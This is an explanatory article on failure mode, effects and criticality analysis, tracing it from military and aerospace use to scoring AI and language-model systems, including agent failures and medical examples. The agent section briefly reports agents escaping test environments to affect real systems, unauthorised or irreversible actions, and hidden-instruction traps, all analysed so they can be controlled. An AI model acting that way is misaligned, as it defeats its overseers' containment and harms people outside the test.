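# Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis for AI Systems: Scoring Occurrence, Severity and Detectability

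## What FMECA is and what its three scores mean

Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) is a reliability engineering method for working out how a system might fail and which possible failures deserve attention first, ideally before anyone builds or uses the system. Analysts break the system into parts or steps, list the ways each can fail, trace the effects of each failure, and rank the failures. Without the ranking, the method is called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Extension to Chapter 3. FMECA*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, that many people now treat the two names as synonyms.

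A common way of ranking failures is to rate how often each one happens (occurrence, O), how bad its effect is (severity, S), and how likely it is to escape notice before it does harm (detectability, D). D is easy to misread because a high score means the failure is hard to detect.

### Where the method came from

FMECA began in the American armed forces. Lundteigen and Rausand date the first guideline, MIL-P-1629, to 9 November 1949, though that date is second-hand. Engineers still work from the 1980 version, MIL-STD-1629A, the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis*. It replaced a ship standard from 1974 and an aeronautical one from 1977.

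By then the space programme had been using the method for over a decade. NASA's *Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1966) gave Apollo engineers guidelines for identifying the hardware that contributed most to unreliability and crew safety problems. Viking, Voyager, Magellan and Galileo later used the method too, according to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's practice note *Failure Modes, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)*. Under that note, engineers start with a single part or circuit block and work upwards, and the project then formally accepts any remaining risk. The aerospace industry had its own text by September 1967, SAE International's *Design Analysis Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)*. Ford brought FMEA into car making in the 1970s, after problems with its Pinto, and the American car industry published a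 joint standard in 1993. Hospitals and food producers also use the method.

The Department of Defense withdrew its standard in August 1998, but a handbook for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Lindsey, 2024), still lists it among the documents that apply.

### One row of the worksheet

The analysis produces a table with one row for each failure mode. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a pump that must deliver between 100 and 110 litres a minute. That requirement alone gives four failure modes: no output, too little output, too much output, and output that fluctuates too much. Suppose the pump cools an engine (the details from here on are invented). The row for "too little output" might look like this.

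| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Cooling-water pump |
| Function | Deliver 100 to 110 litres a minute |
| Failure mode | Output below 100 litres a minute |
| Cause | Worn impeller, the rotating part that drives the water |
| Local effect | Too little water flows through the cooling circuit |
| System effect | The engine overheats and stops |
| Control | Flow meter with an alarm |
| Scores | O = 4, S = 8, D = 3 |

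The function comes before the failure mode because without the figure of 100 litres, nobody could say whether a pump delivering 98 has failed. A control is anything that prevents a failure, detects it or limits its effect. The Department of Defense has one column for detection and another for "compensating provisions", such as a standby pump or an operator who throttles the engine back. It also records effects on the item itself, on the next assembly up and on the whole system, while the table above has only two levels.

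Beginners tend to mix up cause, mode and effect. The mode is the failure someone could observe at the pump itself, such as low output. The cause is the process or defect behind it, and the effect is how it affects the operation of the pump, the cooling circuit or the engine. One mode can have several causes that need different remedies. Low output might come from a worn impeller, a leaking seal or a clogged inlet, and a harder impeller fixes only the worn impeller.

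What counts as a failure mode also depends on the level of the analysis. An engineer analysing a pump's components will list "impeller worn" as a mode, with abrasion as the cause and low output as the effect. In a table for the engine's major subsystems, "insufficient cooling" is the mode and low pump output is the cause. The Department of Defense includes this shift in its procedure. The analyst treats a replaceable module as a system in its own right, and the effects at its outputs then become the module's failure modes one level up. The Department's terms are also inconsistent, because a 1983 revision relabelled failure causes as "engineering failure modes" on the maintenance worksheet but kept the old name on the main worksheet. Anyone comparing two analyses should check the level of each before relying on the column headings.

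### Design and process analyses

The pump row belongs to a design FMEA, in which the items are parts or functions and analysts look for ways the product can fail during its life. In a process FMEA, the items are steps that people or machines carry out. For the factory that assembles the pump, one item might be "tighten the eight housing bolts". The failure mode is a loose bolt, the cause is a fitter who lost count after an interruption, and the effect is a leak some weeks after delivery. Lundteigen and Rausand extend process analysis beyond manufacturing to maintenance and operation.

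Whether the table lists process steps or parts decides whether people appear in it. For a process, Lindsey has the analyst consider human error at every step, together with the controls against it. A parts list has no natural place for the person who fits the parts, and Lundteigen and Rausand say one weakness of FMECA is that analysts too easily forget human errors. Lindsey also describes an interface analysis, which covers what passes between two elements (data, power, mechanical force) and the damage that a bad exchange can do on either side.

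### Two things called criticality

Engineers use the word "criticality" for two quite different numbers. In the military version it is a quantity that the analyst calculates from failure-rate data. For one failure mode, within one class of severity,

C = β × α × λ × t

Here λ is the part's failure rate and t is the operating time. The factor α is the share of the part's failures that occur in this mode, and β is the probability that the effect in question follows if the mode occurs.

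Take the pump again. Let it fail 10 times per million hours (λ), with 30 per cent of its failures being low output (α = 0.3), and let low output stop the engine half the time (β = 0.5). The mission lasts 1,000 hours. Multiplying λ by t gives 0.01, or one pump failure in a hundred missions. Multiplying by α leaves 0.003 failures of the low-output kind, and multiplying by β leaves

C = 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.00001 × 1,000 = 0.0015

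which amounts to three stopped engines in two thousand missions. Because C is an expected number of events, an analyst can add up the values for different modes in the same severity class to get a figure for the whole part.

The Department of Defense gives an example of this kind. A part has a base rate of 0.10 failures per million hours, and correction factors for application, environment and quality (1.5, 40 and 1.2) raise it to 7.2. Two of the part's failure modes fall in the same severity class, with α at 0.3 and 0.2. With β at 0.5 and a mission phase of one hour, their values are 1.08 and 0.72, which add up to 1.80 for the part. A third mode, with α at 0.5, is left out of the sum because its effects belong to a milder class. The Department multiplies these values by a million to avoid writing long strings of zeros. On the same scale, the pump's 0.0015 would be 1,500.

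Criticality numbers are less precise than they look. In that example, the environmental factor alone multiplies the result by forty. The Department describes β as the analyst's judgement, and allows judgement for α too when data are missing. It concludes that criticality numbers should be used only to indicate relative priorities.

Severity is a label with four categories, from minor (unscheduled repair) to catastrophic (possible death or loss of the weapon system), and is not a factor in the formula. The analyst places each failure mode on a criticality matrix, a grid of severity against probability, with the most urgent modes towards the corner where both are high. If no failure rates exist, the analyst can replace C on the probability axis with five verbal levels, from "frequent" to "extremely unlikely". The analyst describes detection in words and does not give it a number.

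The second meaning is the familiar one in car manufacturing. A team rates each failure mode for severity, occurrence and detectability, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the ratings into a risk priority number:

RPN = S × O × D

The pump's RPN is 8 × 4 × 3 = 96, on a scale from 1 to 1,000. Analysts can calculate it without a measured failure rate, which is a large part of its appeal and also a reason to be wary of it. Removing the flow meter would raise D from 3 to 9 and triple the RPN to 288, although the impeller would wear no faster and an overheated engine would be no worse. The method has long since returned to aerospace, where Lindsey computes an RPN for spacecraft from three ratings that go up to 5.

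### What the ratings measure

The occurrence score rates how often a failure mode or its cause arises, and the severity score rates how bad the effect is. A higher score means a more frequent occurrence or a worse effect. Lundteigen and Rausand judge severity by the worst realistic effect on the whole system, so the pump's severity score of 8 is based on the stopped engine rather than the missing litres.

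Detectability needs more care, partly because practitioners disagree about when a failure has to be detected. On the ten-point scale that Lundteigen and Rausand reproduce, a failure scores 1 or 2 if checks will almost certainly find it before the product reaches the customer, and 10 if they will not or cannot. The Department of Defense instead considers what an operator can notice while the equipment is running. The pump's flow meter helps only with this second kind of detection, since it is not in use until after delivery. The definition given at the start, escaping notice *before it does harm*, can cover both kinds if the analysts write down which checks they are counting.

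Even specialists can confuse the direction of the scale. In Lindsey's table of ratings, 5 means that nobody will detect, prevent or mitigate the failure, but in the legend to the sample worksheet, 5 means that someone will very likely avoid or mitigate its effects. An analyst who scored from the legend would push the best-guarded failures to the top of the list. Lindsey's rating also combines prevention and mitigation with detection, so a 5 at Goddard is not quite equivalent to a 10 in a factory.

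All three ratings are ordinal, meaning that their numbers give an order but not the distances between the steps. In a set of frequency classes given by Lundteigen and Rausand, class 2 is a failure once in 100 years and class 4 is a failure once a year, so going from class 2 to class 4 doubles the rating but multiplies the frequency by a hundred. Severity ratings don't correspond to any such measurable quantity. On one of their scales, minor damage to the system scores 1 to 3, while major injury and death score 10, and no one can say how many damaged systems add up to a death.

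A C of 0.003 therefore means twice as many expected losses as a C of 0.0015, but an RPN of 192 does not mean twice the risk of an RPN of 96. The section on combining the scores discusses whether to multiply such ratings at all. Lundteigen and Rausand also warn that O, S, D and the RPN can mean something different in every FMECA, and that companies find it very difficult to share them.

### The ground rules

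Before filling in the first row, the analysts agree on their assumptions. Under Lindsey's rules for Goddard, which are typical, analysts assume that only one failure mode exists at a time and that everything else is as designed, as good as new, within its limits of use and supplied with enough fuel or other consumables. They leave out sabotage and misuse. Analysts usually also assume that all inputs to the item, including power and commands, are present and at their nominal values. When they consider a worn impeller, for example, they assume that the electricity supply is steady and the flow meter works.

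These assumptions keep the job manageable. A system with 100 failure modes needs 100 rows, but it has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 161,700 possible triples, too many for any team to write up. The Department of Defense did make exceptions to the single-failure rule. If nobody can detect a failure, the analyst must also look for a second failure that would combine with it into a critical or catastrophic one. For a safety device or a back-up, the analyst must also assume the conditions in which it is needed. For example, a dead flow meter does no harm by itself, so its row would look trivial under the single-failure rule, but harm occurs when the impeller then wears out and no alarm sounds. Even with these exceptions, Lundteigen and Rausand list multiple failures among the things for which FMECA is not suitable.

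The ground rules for an FMEA can lead engineers to miss hazards. In 1986, the year of the Challenger disaster, McDonnell Douglas's *Independent Orbiter Assessment* examined the instructions behind the space shuttle orbiter's existing FMEA, looking for omissions and ambiguities that might keep engineers from identifying safety-critical items.

The assumption of nominal inputs also excludes harm caused by a part that works as designed on an input its designer never imagined. This doesn't count as a failure on the worksheet, so it gets no row. The gap is tolerable for a pump, which handles a narrow range of inputs, but much less so for software. A later section covers failures that break the ground rules. The Department of Defense excluded software entirely from the scope of its 1980 standard.

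## Choosing what to analyse and listing the ways it can fail

Engineers have since extended the worksheet to software. SAE International's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026) is a standard for any product, process or software, at every stage of its life. Most of the columns stay the same, but the item column takes more thought because programs and AI systems have no close equivalent to a pump's parts list.

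### Ordinary software

Software does not wear out. A program that has run for ten years is bit for bit the same as when it was installed. If it fails, the cause is a mistake in its design or code that has no effect until a particular input or situation triggers it.

Suppose the cooling pump from the last section has a controller that raises the low-flow alarm. The controller takes one reading a minute from the flow meter and averages the last ten. It has no readings just after a restart, so the programmer filled the ten places with a normal value, 105 litres. If the controller restarts while the pump is delivering only 90 litres, the first reading lowers the average to 103.5. The average doesn't fall below the alarm threshold of 100 until the fourth reading, so the alarm comes three minutes late.

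Every copy of this controller will make the same mistake whenever a restart coincides with low flow, and at no other time. A second, identical controller would be no use as a back-up because it would compute the same wrong average after the same power cut.

Nobody can list in advance all the ways code might be wrong, so analysts can instead take each function the program performs, or each message it sends, and check it against a short list of guide words: missing, wrong, late, unrequested. The low-flow alarm might never sound, name the wrong pump, sound too late to save the engine, or sound when the flow is normal, so the operator learns to ignore it. The row for the late alarm could look like this.

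| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Sound an alarm within a minute of the flow falling below 100 litres |
| Guide word | Late |
| Failure mode | Alarm sounds more than a minute after the flow falls |
| Cause | After a restart, the average includes made-up readings |
| Trigger | Controller restarts while the flow is low |
| Local effect | Display shows normal flow |
| System effect | Engine overheats before the operator reacts |
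| Control | Test restarts at low flow before release |

An analyst could write the function, the failure mode and the effects without opening the code, but would have to find the averaging routine to write the cause. The row for the trigger is not standard. It is included because the cause of a software failure, on its own, gives little indication of how often the failure will happen.

Guide words work only on specified functions. If the specification sets the alarm at 80 litres when the engine needs 100, the analyst will have no failure to record for a program that follows the specification exactly.

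### Where to draw the boundary around an AI system

Reading the code does not reveal why a trained model failed. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues point out in *Introducing The ML FMEA* that people write the rules of conventional software explicitly, whereas it is hard to see how a machine learning model reaches a decision. The model's performance can also drop when the inputs it receives in use differ from its training data.

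The analyst therefore has to choose what to put in the item column, and that choice affects which failures they find. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give the example of an assistant for maintenance technicians. The assistant retrieves a procedure that a newer one has replaced, its language model presents the old procedure as current, and the technician follows it. When each component is examined separately, none appears to have failed.

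An analyst studying the development process might write that nobody removed the old procedure from the document collection. One studying the technician's work would record that the technician acted without checking the date. One studying the assistant's answers would record "outdated procedure given as current", and one studying the assistant as an agent, a system that acts through tools, would record that it skipped a check on its source. All four descriptions are correct, and each suggests a different repair.

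### The development process

Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving vehicles, and the testing company TÜV Rheinland released the ML FMEA in 2025. It analyses the steps a team takes to make and maintain a model. At Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, the method's developers explained that they treat the model as an output of this process, much as a car maker treats a car, and expect a good process to produce a good model. They had noticed that safety standards called for a systematic analysis of machine learning without explaining how to do one. For instance, an international technical report on AI and functional safety lists FMEA "at the process level" but gives little guidance.

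Schmitt and colleagues describe several potential failures for each of the method's eleven steps, with a mitigation for almost every failure. The table gives one failure from each step.

| Step | A potential failure | A suggested control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | The team requests too little data | Define the problem and goals clearly |
| 2. Collect data | Data collected by hand do not match the request | Automate collection and monitor it |
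| 3. Ingest data | A security breach exposes sensitive data | Encryption, access controls, audit logs |
| 4. Validate data | Anomalies go unnoticed | Automatic checks for outliers, gaps and duplicates |
| 5. Preprocess data | The team handles missing values poorly | Standard cleaning procedures |
| 6. Train model | The model overfits, learning its training examples too closely | Cross-validation on different subsets of the data |
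| 7. Tune model | Redundant features make the model less accurate | Select features by importance |
| 8. Analyse model | The team relies on a single metric | Use several metrics |
| 9. Deploy model | Nobody can restore an earlier version | Build in a rollback feature |
| 10. Validate model | The test set derives from other data in the project | Collect an independent test set |
| 11. Analyse model feedback | Performance drifts and nobody notices | Monitor for drift; set safety indicators |

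Schmitt and colleagues also supply a worksheet that already lists the steps, failure modes, causes and controls. The team using it adds the effects and scores. One row for the preprocessing step reads as follows.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pipeline step | Preprocess data |
| Guide word | Missing |
| Failure mode | Insufficient data processing |
| Cause | Poor handling of missing values can introduce biases |
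| Control | Standardise data cleaning procedures |
| Effect on the higher-level system or customer | The team fills this in |
| S, O, D and RPN | The team fills these in |

Suppose a vehicle's sensors lose readings in heavy rain, and the team's cleaning script deletes every record with a gap. The script removes most of the rainy-weather records from the training data, so the model performs badly on wet roads. The team could fill in the effect column from there. A tester who saw only the finished model would know that it performed badly in rain, but not that the team had once had the missing data.

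For the same step, the guide words "Incorrect" and "Too little" again lead to the same failure mode, insufficient preprocessing, caused by bad scaling and inadequate feature engineering (turning raw data into quantities a model can learn from). The guide words therefore separate the causes but leave the failure mode vague. Some controls also match their causes poorly. The control for inadequate feature engineering is to document the transformations, which would help someone trace the problem later but would not supply the missing feature. A team that adopts the worksheet should check that each control addresses its cause before counting it.

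Analysing the process is most useful when the usual diagnosis is too general. The authors explained at the event that teams often respond to a model's errors by proposing better training data, when the images may have been adequate and the people labelling them may have made the same mistake throughout. Teams can record that mistake in the process worksheet. They can also record a test set that isn't independent, which makes every result look better than it should and which no one would discover from the results.

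Most of these rows describe failures that are several steps removed from any harm. Nobody can judge the severity of a labelling error without knowing what the model is for, and the authors said that severity figures have to come from the FMEA of the whole system, while occurrence figures feed into it. They also said that the ML FMEA does not replace a hazard analysis, and one of them said that as a safety assessor he would object to a team that used it without one. The method is also limited in practice because a hospital or firm that buys a finished model can't inspect most of the steps that produced it.

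In 2025 the method was still largely a concept, and it used the standard severity, occurrence and detection columns. Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The ML FMEA in Action*, revised it after applying it to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. They added a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses hazards at the level of the whole system. They had previously expected teams to do this analysis elsewhere. A new "Step 5" covers how teams construct ground truth or reward signals. Ground truth is the set of answers that developers treat as correct when training or testing a model, and a reward signal is the score that a system learns to increase by trial and error. Step 5 was preprocessing in the first version, so anyone comparing worksheets should match the steps by name, not number.

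The 2026 revision also has its own criteria for S, O and D, because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous for machine learning. To score occurrence, for example, a factory can count loose bolts per thousand pumps. But if a team writes one mistaken rule into its labelling instructions, the mistake happens once and may affect every image and every later prediction. Two competent analysts could give it the lowest and the highest score on the same scale, depending on whether they counted the mistake itself or the images and predictions it affected.

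### A step in a workflow

An analyst can also ignore how the model was built and analyse its use as one step in somebody's work. The medical-imaging FMEA whose scores appear in the section on combining scores takes this approach.

An emergency department might use software to mark suspected fractures on X-rays. A radiographer takes the image, the software marks it, a doctor reads it, and the patient gets a cast or goes home. The guide words used for ordinary software apply to the marking step with little change. The software may miss a fracture, mark the wrong place, return its result after the patient has left, or mark a healthy bone. Someone who knows hospitals will add that the result may end up in another patient's file.

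A test of the model's accuracy would not reveal late or misfiled results, yet these may do as much harm as a missed fracture. A workflow analysis also includes people in the table. Pan and colleagues list unclear escalation paths and automation bias (a person's tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily) among the conditions that influence whether anyone detects and contains a technical failure. Both can be causes in the doctor's row.

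The model itself is a single box. "Misses a fracture" takes up one row, whether the image was blurred, the bone was a child's, or the training data contained no images from that make of scanner. These causes need different remedies, so an analyst may have to break the model down and use a process worksheet for that row alone. The doctor is listed as the control on the software's errors, which is reasonable only if the doctor examines the image just as carefully when the software has found nothing.

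### The output

With a language model, the item can be the text it produces, and each type of error in the text is a failure mode. The Geneva study discussed in the section on repeatability has 14 such modes. An auditor needs the text and something reliable to compare it with, but not access to the model or its developers. Errors of each type are also easy to count and can be reported per thousand texts.

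Pan and colleagues mention two public cases that show why the failure types should be specific. A report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government contained apparent AI-generated errors, including references that do not exist and an invented quotation from a court. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares. Both might be described as a model making things up, but they differ in their effects and in who might catch them. A reader can expose a false reference by looking it up, whereas a customer has little reason to doubt an airline's own answer and may buy a ticket because of it.

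An analysis of texts does not identify causes, and it misses failures that happen to produce a correct text. Suppose a model copies a dose from another patient's record and the two patients are on the same dose. An auditor would mark the text as correct. Pan and colleagues would count it as a failure, because they treat a right answer reached through unsound reasoning as a reasoning failure. They also count a system as behaving reliably when it detects that a conclusion lacks support and refers the case to a person. An auditor looking for gaps in the text might record the same behaviour as "missing". The analysts should decide beforehand whether "no date found, please check" is a failure or a control that worked.

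### The agent and its surroundings

A list of text errors is not enough for a system that takes actions. An agent may send a message, change a database or spend money, and it may do harm along the way even if its final answer is good. Pan and colleagues sort the failures of such systems into four levels.

At Level 1 a technical component fails, such as when the model makes a wrong prediction or a changed interface breaks a tool call. Level 2 is the operational loop in which the agent reads its situation, plans and acts. The agent may choose the wrong tool, rely on an outdated memory or retry without limit, even though each output looks plausible. Level 3 concerns conduct, such as acting without authorisation, breaching privacy or taking an irreversible step. Level 4 covers networks of agents and how people govern them. Failures at this level include facts getting lost when one agent summarises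 for the next.

Levels 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. For Level 2 the analyst checks whether the agent applied its own safeguards and stopping rules, and for Level 3 whether its actions stayed within its permissions. Pan and colleagues illustrate failures at every level with recent cyber evaluations in which agents broke out of test environments and affected real systems. The agents found a path out (Level 1), kept going past the intended boundary (Level 2), had unauthorised effects on real systems (Level 3), and exposed weak oversight of the test (Level 4). An analyst who counts such an incident once at each level will report one failure as four.

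Pan and colleagues also suggest filling in the function column by giving each agent a standard operating procedure like a human operator's. It would list permitted tools and targets, forbidden actions, conditions for stopping, and actions that need a person's confirmation. Without something like this, analysts can't tell an unauthorised action from an unusual one. Pan and colleagues insist that software outside the agent enforce the permissions, so that the agent can't waive them.

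Their AI-FMEA has twelve rows, shown here with one or two of the signals and controls for each.

| Failure mode | Signal that it is happening | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Drift in the inputs or in what counts as correct | Errors on a fixed set of check cases | Drift monitoring, targeted re-evaluation |
| Brittleness | Answer changes greatly after a paraphrase or tool fault | Validation of formats, safe fallback |
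| Miscalibration | Errors made with high confidence | Calibration, referral to a person |
| Hallucination, or unsupported generation | Missing citations, contradictions with sources | Checks on where each claim comes from |
| Unsound reasoning | Contradictory answers on repeated runs | Checks on the reasoning before any action |
| Unsafe actions | Attempts at destructive tool calls | Minimum permissions, independent gate, rollback |
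| Tool or environment failure | Sudden rise in tool errors | Health monitoring, automatic cut-offs |
| Poisoned or outdated memory | Reuse of stale information | Filters on what enters memory, expiry |
| Information loss between agents | Critical facts missing after a handover | Structured handovers, fewer of them |
| Harmful group behaviour among agents | Conformity, deadlock | Arbitration, preservation of dissent |
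| Traps set for agents, such as hidden instructions | Anomalies in the origin of content | Isolation, testing by simulated attack |
| Failure to contain an evaluation | Traffic across the boundary of the test | Lists of allowed destinations, automatic isolation |

The full table adds levels and typical causes. It has no S, O or D scores and no column for effects, so an analyst would have to work out what harm each failure causes before scoring its severity.

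The twelve entries are also different kinds of thing. By the definitions in the last section, drift is usually a cause, a trap is something an attacker does, and an unsafe action is a failure mode. If a document collection drifts out of date, an agent may make an unsupported claim and then act on it unsafely, so one event can involve three entries. Scoring and ranking all twelve would therefore mean comparing steps in the same causal chain.

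The table is better used as a checklist for writing narrower rows that an analyst could score. For example, Pan and colleagues give excess permissions and a mistaken target as typical causes of "unsafe actions". For an agent meant to delete temporary files from a test folder (another invented case), the failure mode would be "deletes files from the live folder". The effect would be that customers lose data, the signal would be a mismatch between the target and the task, and the controls would be an independent gate and a means of restoring the files.

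Analysing a whole agent covers permissions, memory and irreversible actions, which an analysis of texts or training steps leaves out, but it requires much more information. Without a log that links each action to the tools, permissions and memory behind it, the analyst can record that files disappeared but can only guess why. Level 4 includes some failures that arise from interactions, which a later section discusses.

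### Fairness and ethical failures

Several groups have adapted FMEA to failures of fairness and ethics. Raji and colleagues (2020) included it in a framework for companies auditing their own algorithms. Li and Chignell's FMEA-AI uses it to assess how AI systems affect fairness, and TAI-PRM includes it in a framework for managing the risks of AI projects, with the aim of making AI trustworthy. Rismani (2022) interviewed 30 industry practitioners about adapting FMEA and STPA, a systems-based method, to the social and ethical risks of machine learning.

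A system's unfairness may not be visible in any single output. Suppose the fracture software misses 5 per cent of fractures in men and 9 per cent in women. A single worksheet row for "misses a fracture" would average the two rates and hide the difference. The failure mode therefore has to describe a group of outputs, for instance "misses fractures more often in women than in men by more than one percentage point". Someone must first choose the groups and the tolerable gap, which is an ethical choice that engineers can't look up in a data sheet. The people harmed may not be users of the system, so an effects column that covers only customers will omit them.

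### The discharge summaries

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. A hospital uses a language model to draft discharge summaries, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and what should happen next. A physician reviews, corrects and signs each draft. Auditors have compared 1,000 drafts with the patients' records.

The item is the draft. For this analysis, its function is to list every medicine the patient should be taking, with the right dose, and to give the date of the follow-up appointment. The analysts choose three failure modes.

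| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | A current medicine is omitted | A dose is wrong | The follow-up date is wrong |
| Possible cause | Only a scanned letter mentions the medicine | The model used the dose from before a change | The record also contains a cancelled appointment |
| Possible effect | Patient stops a medicine they need | Patient takes too much or too little | Patient misses the appointment |
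| Existing control | Physician's review | Physician's review | Physician's review |

The hospital bought the model, so it can't fill in a process worksheet for the training. It identifies the failure modes by analysing the model's output, and the control by looking at the workflow around that output.

Even these short descriptions need boundaries. If a medicine is missing, its dose is missing too, and the auditors should count the error only under A. A draft can contain both A and B if they affect different medicines. A draft with no follow-up date doesn't quite fit C, so the analysts must either widen C or add a row.

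The guide words from ordinary software help identify failures the list leaves out. A is "missing", while B and C are "wrong". A real worksheet would also include an "unrequested" failure, such as a medicine the patient has never taken, and a "late" one, such as a draft that arrives after the patient has gone home.

Replacing much of this list with one row called "hallucination" would leave out A and part of B. In the AI-FMEA by Pan and colleagues, the term covers generation without support from a source. In A the model generated nothing, although a missing heart medicine could be the most dangerous error in the summary. In B, a dose that the model made up is a hallucination, but a dose copied faithfully from an old prescription is not, because it has a source, though it is no safer for the patient.

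Scoring is the bigger difficulty, because a hallucination row would need a single severity score for an invented dose and an invented appointment date, and a single detectability score even if physicians check doses against the prescription chart and never check dates. If two models each produced ten hallucinations in 1,000 drafts, one only in dates and the other only in doses, they would look equally good on the worksheet. The errors also need different remedies, such as an automatic comparison with the prescription system for wrong doses and a link to the appointment system for wrong dates.

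A workable rule is to split a failure mode when its parts differ clearly in their effects, in how easily someone would notice them, or in the control they need. By that rule even B may be too broad, since it groups a slightly low dose of a mild painkiller with ten times too much insulin. But splitting too finely leaves little data for scoring occurrence. If the analysts divided dose errors into fifty kinds, most would turn up once or never in 1,000 drafts.

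## Scoring occurrence

For hardware, the occurrence score (O) is usually based on a failure rate. An engineer runs many pumps of the same type and divides the number of failures by the total running hours to get a rate like the 10 failures per million hours in the first section. This works because the pumps are nearly alike and each hour of running is another chance for a pump to fail.

A language model can err only when it is used, and whether it does depends on the case it receives and often on a random element in how it generates text. For an AI system, the counterpart of an hourly failure rate is therefore the share of cases, under stated conditions, in which the error appears. The conditions include the version of the model, its instructions, the records it reads and the people who use it. For example, an omission rate measured on short surgical stays may be much lower than the rate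 for elderly patients on fifteen medicines.

The US Department of Defense's safety standard MIL-STD-882E, as quoted by the software-testing vendor LDRA, states that the failure probability of a single software function "cannot be based on historical data". Software is generally written for one application, so assessors instead consider how much control it exercises. The objection to historical data has less force for a model that handles thousands of similar cases, because an auditor can count its errors directly. It still applies to error rates borrowed from another hospital or task.

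### Scales and their bands

An occurrence scale divides the possible frequencies into bands and gives each band a score. Teams set their own bands. In *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* (Yousefinezhadi, Attar Jannesar Nobari and colleagues, 2016), the staff of two intensive care units in Tehran used a scale based on calendar time.

| Score | How often the failure happens |
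|---|---|
| 10 | More than once in an eight-hour shift |
| 9 | Once a day |
| 8 | Once in 3 days |
| 7 | Once a week |
| 6 | Once a month |
| 5 | Once in 3 months |
| 4 | Once in 8 months |
| 3 | Once in 2 years |
| 2 | Once in 6 years |

The printed entry for a score of 1 is "more than one time" in six years, presumably a slip for "less than".

The medical-imaging FMEA mentioned in the last section scores occurrence by the percentage of cases in which a failure happens. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2024) takes its ten-point scale from a task group of American medical physicists. The scale runs from 1 for failures in fewer than 0.01% of cases to 10 for failures in more than 5%.

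Converting one scale into the other requires knowing how many cases there are in a given period. For example, a procedure that goes wrong 6% of the time scores 10 on the percentage scale, but if staff carry it out only twice a month, it fails about once in eight months, which scores 4 on the Tehran scale. A bedside monitor that takes a reading every four seconds and gets 0.005% of them wrong scores 1 on the percentage scale, but it makes about one error a day, which scores 9 on the Tehran scale.

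The calendar scale helps a ward manager predict how many incidents will occur. But an AI system's score on this scale rises when more people use the system, even if the system is no worse. A percentage scale avoids this, as long as the team also records the volume of use.

### Scoring the 1,000 drafts

The hospital in the invented example uses five bands. A failure scores 1 if it occurs in fewer than 0.01% of drafts, 2 if it occurs in 0.01% to 0.1%, 3 if in 0.1% to 1%, 4 if in 1% to 5%, and 5 if in more than 5%. The audit gives these results.

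| Failure mode | Drafts affected, out of 1,000 | Share | 95% interval | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a current medicine is omitted | 30 | 3% | 2.0–4.3% | 4 |
| B: a dose is wrong | 2 | 0.2% | 0.02–0.72% | 3 |
| C: the follow-up date is wrong | 80 | 8% | 6.4–9.9% | 5 |

Another 1,000 drafts would give a slightly different count, so the interval shows which true rates fit reasonably well with the count in this audit. If the true rate of wrong doses were 0.02%, an audit of this size would find two or more only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.72%, the audit would find two or fewer about as rarely.

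The intervals for A and C each lie within one band, so more auditing under the same conditions would probably not change their scores. B's interval spans two bands, so its score could be 2 or 3. If an audit of 6,000 drafts found twelve wrong doses, the share would still be 0.2%, but the interval would shrink to roughly 0.10–0.35% and just fit inside the band for 3. Until more drafts are audited, a cautious team can score each mode by the upper end of its interval, which here leaves all three scores unchanged.

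Low scores need far more data than most teams expect. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent cases all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, a team needs this chance to be no more than 0.05, so

n = ln 20 / p

For the lowest band, p is 0.0001, so n is about 30,000 cases without a failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 cases. By the same formula, 1,000 drafts without a failure support only a claim that the rate is below 0.3%. A failure mode that the auditors never saw, such as including a medicine the patient has never taken, would therefore still score 3 under the cautious rule.

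The 30,000 cases must also be independent. If a faulty scanner makes the letters from one clinic unreadable for a week, the model may omit medicines from forty drafts for a single reason. Forty drafts from forty unrelated patients would tell the auditors much more. (A later section discusses several agents that fail together.)

### Test sets that do not match use

Before a system goes into use, teams have no real cases to audit, so they use test results instead. Ranjith (2026), in *Applying FMEA to AI-Augmented Medical Devices*, recommends the common shortcut of taking the failure rate to be about 6% if a model is 94% accurate on its validation data.

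For example, a model that looks for lesions might be tested on a set of scans in which half contain one. If it misses 10% of the lesions and raises a false alarm on 2% of the healthy scans, its accuracy is 94%. In the clinic, only 2% of scans contain a lesion, so missed lesions affect 0.2% of all scans and false alarms about 2%. These rates score 3 and 4 on the hospital's five-band scale, whereas the shortcut gives 5 for both. The remedy is to measure the error rate separately for each kind of case and weight it by how common that kind is in use.

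The way researchers select cases can be just as misleading. In the trial *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts judged 1.1% of 1,000 outputs unsafe and another 3.1% somewhat unsafe. All 1,000 came with red alerts, which the tool raised when it classified something in the notes as incorrect or harmful, so the rates don't carry over to outputs without one.

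Test cases may also be simpler than real ones. For example, a test made up of single messages cannot show how the course of a conversation affects a model's performance. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) report in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* that the course of a conversation makes language models worse, relative to clinicians, at detecting suicidal ideation.

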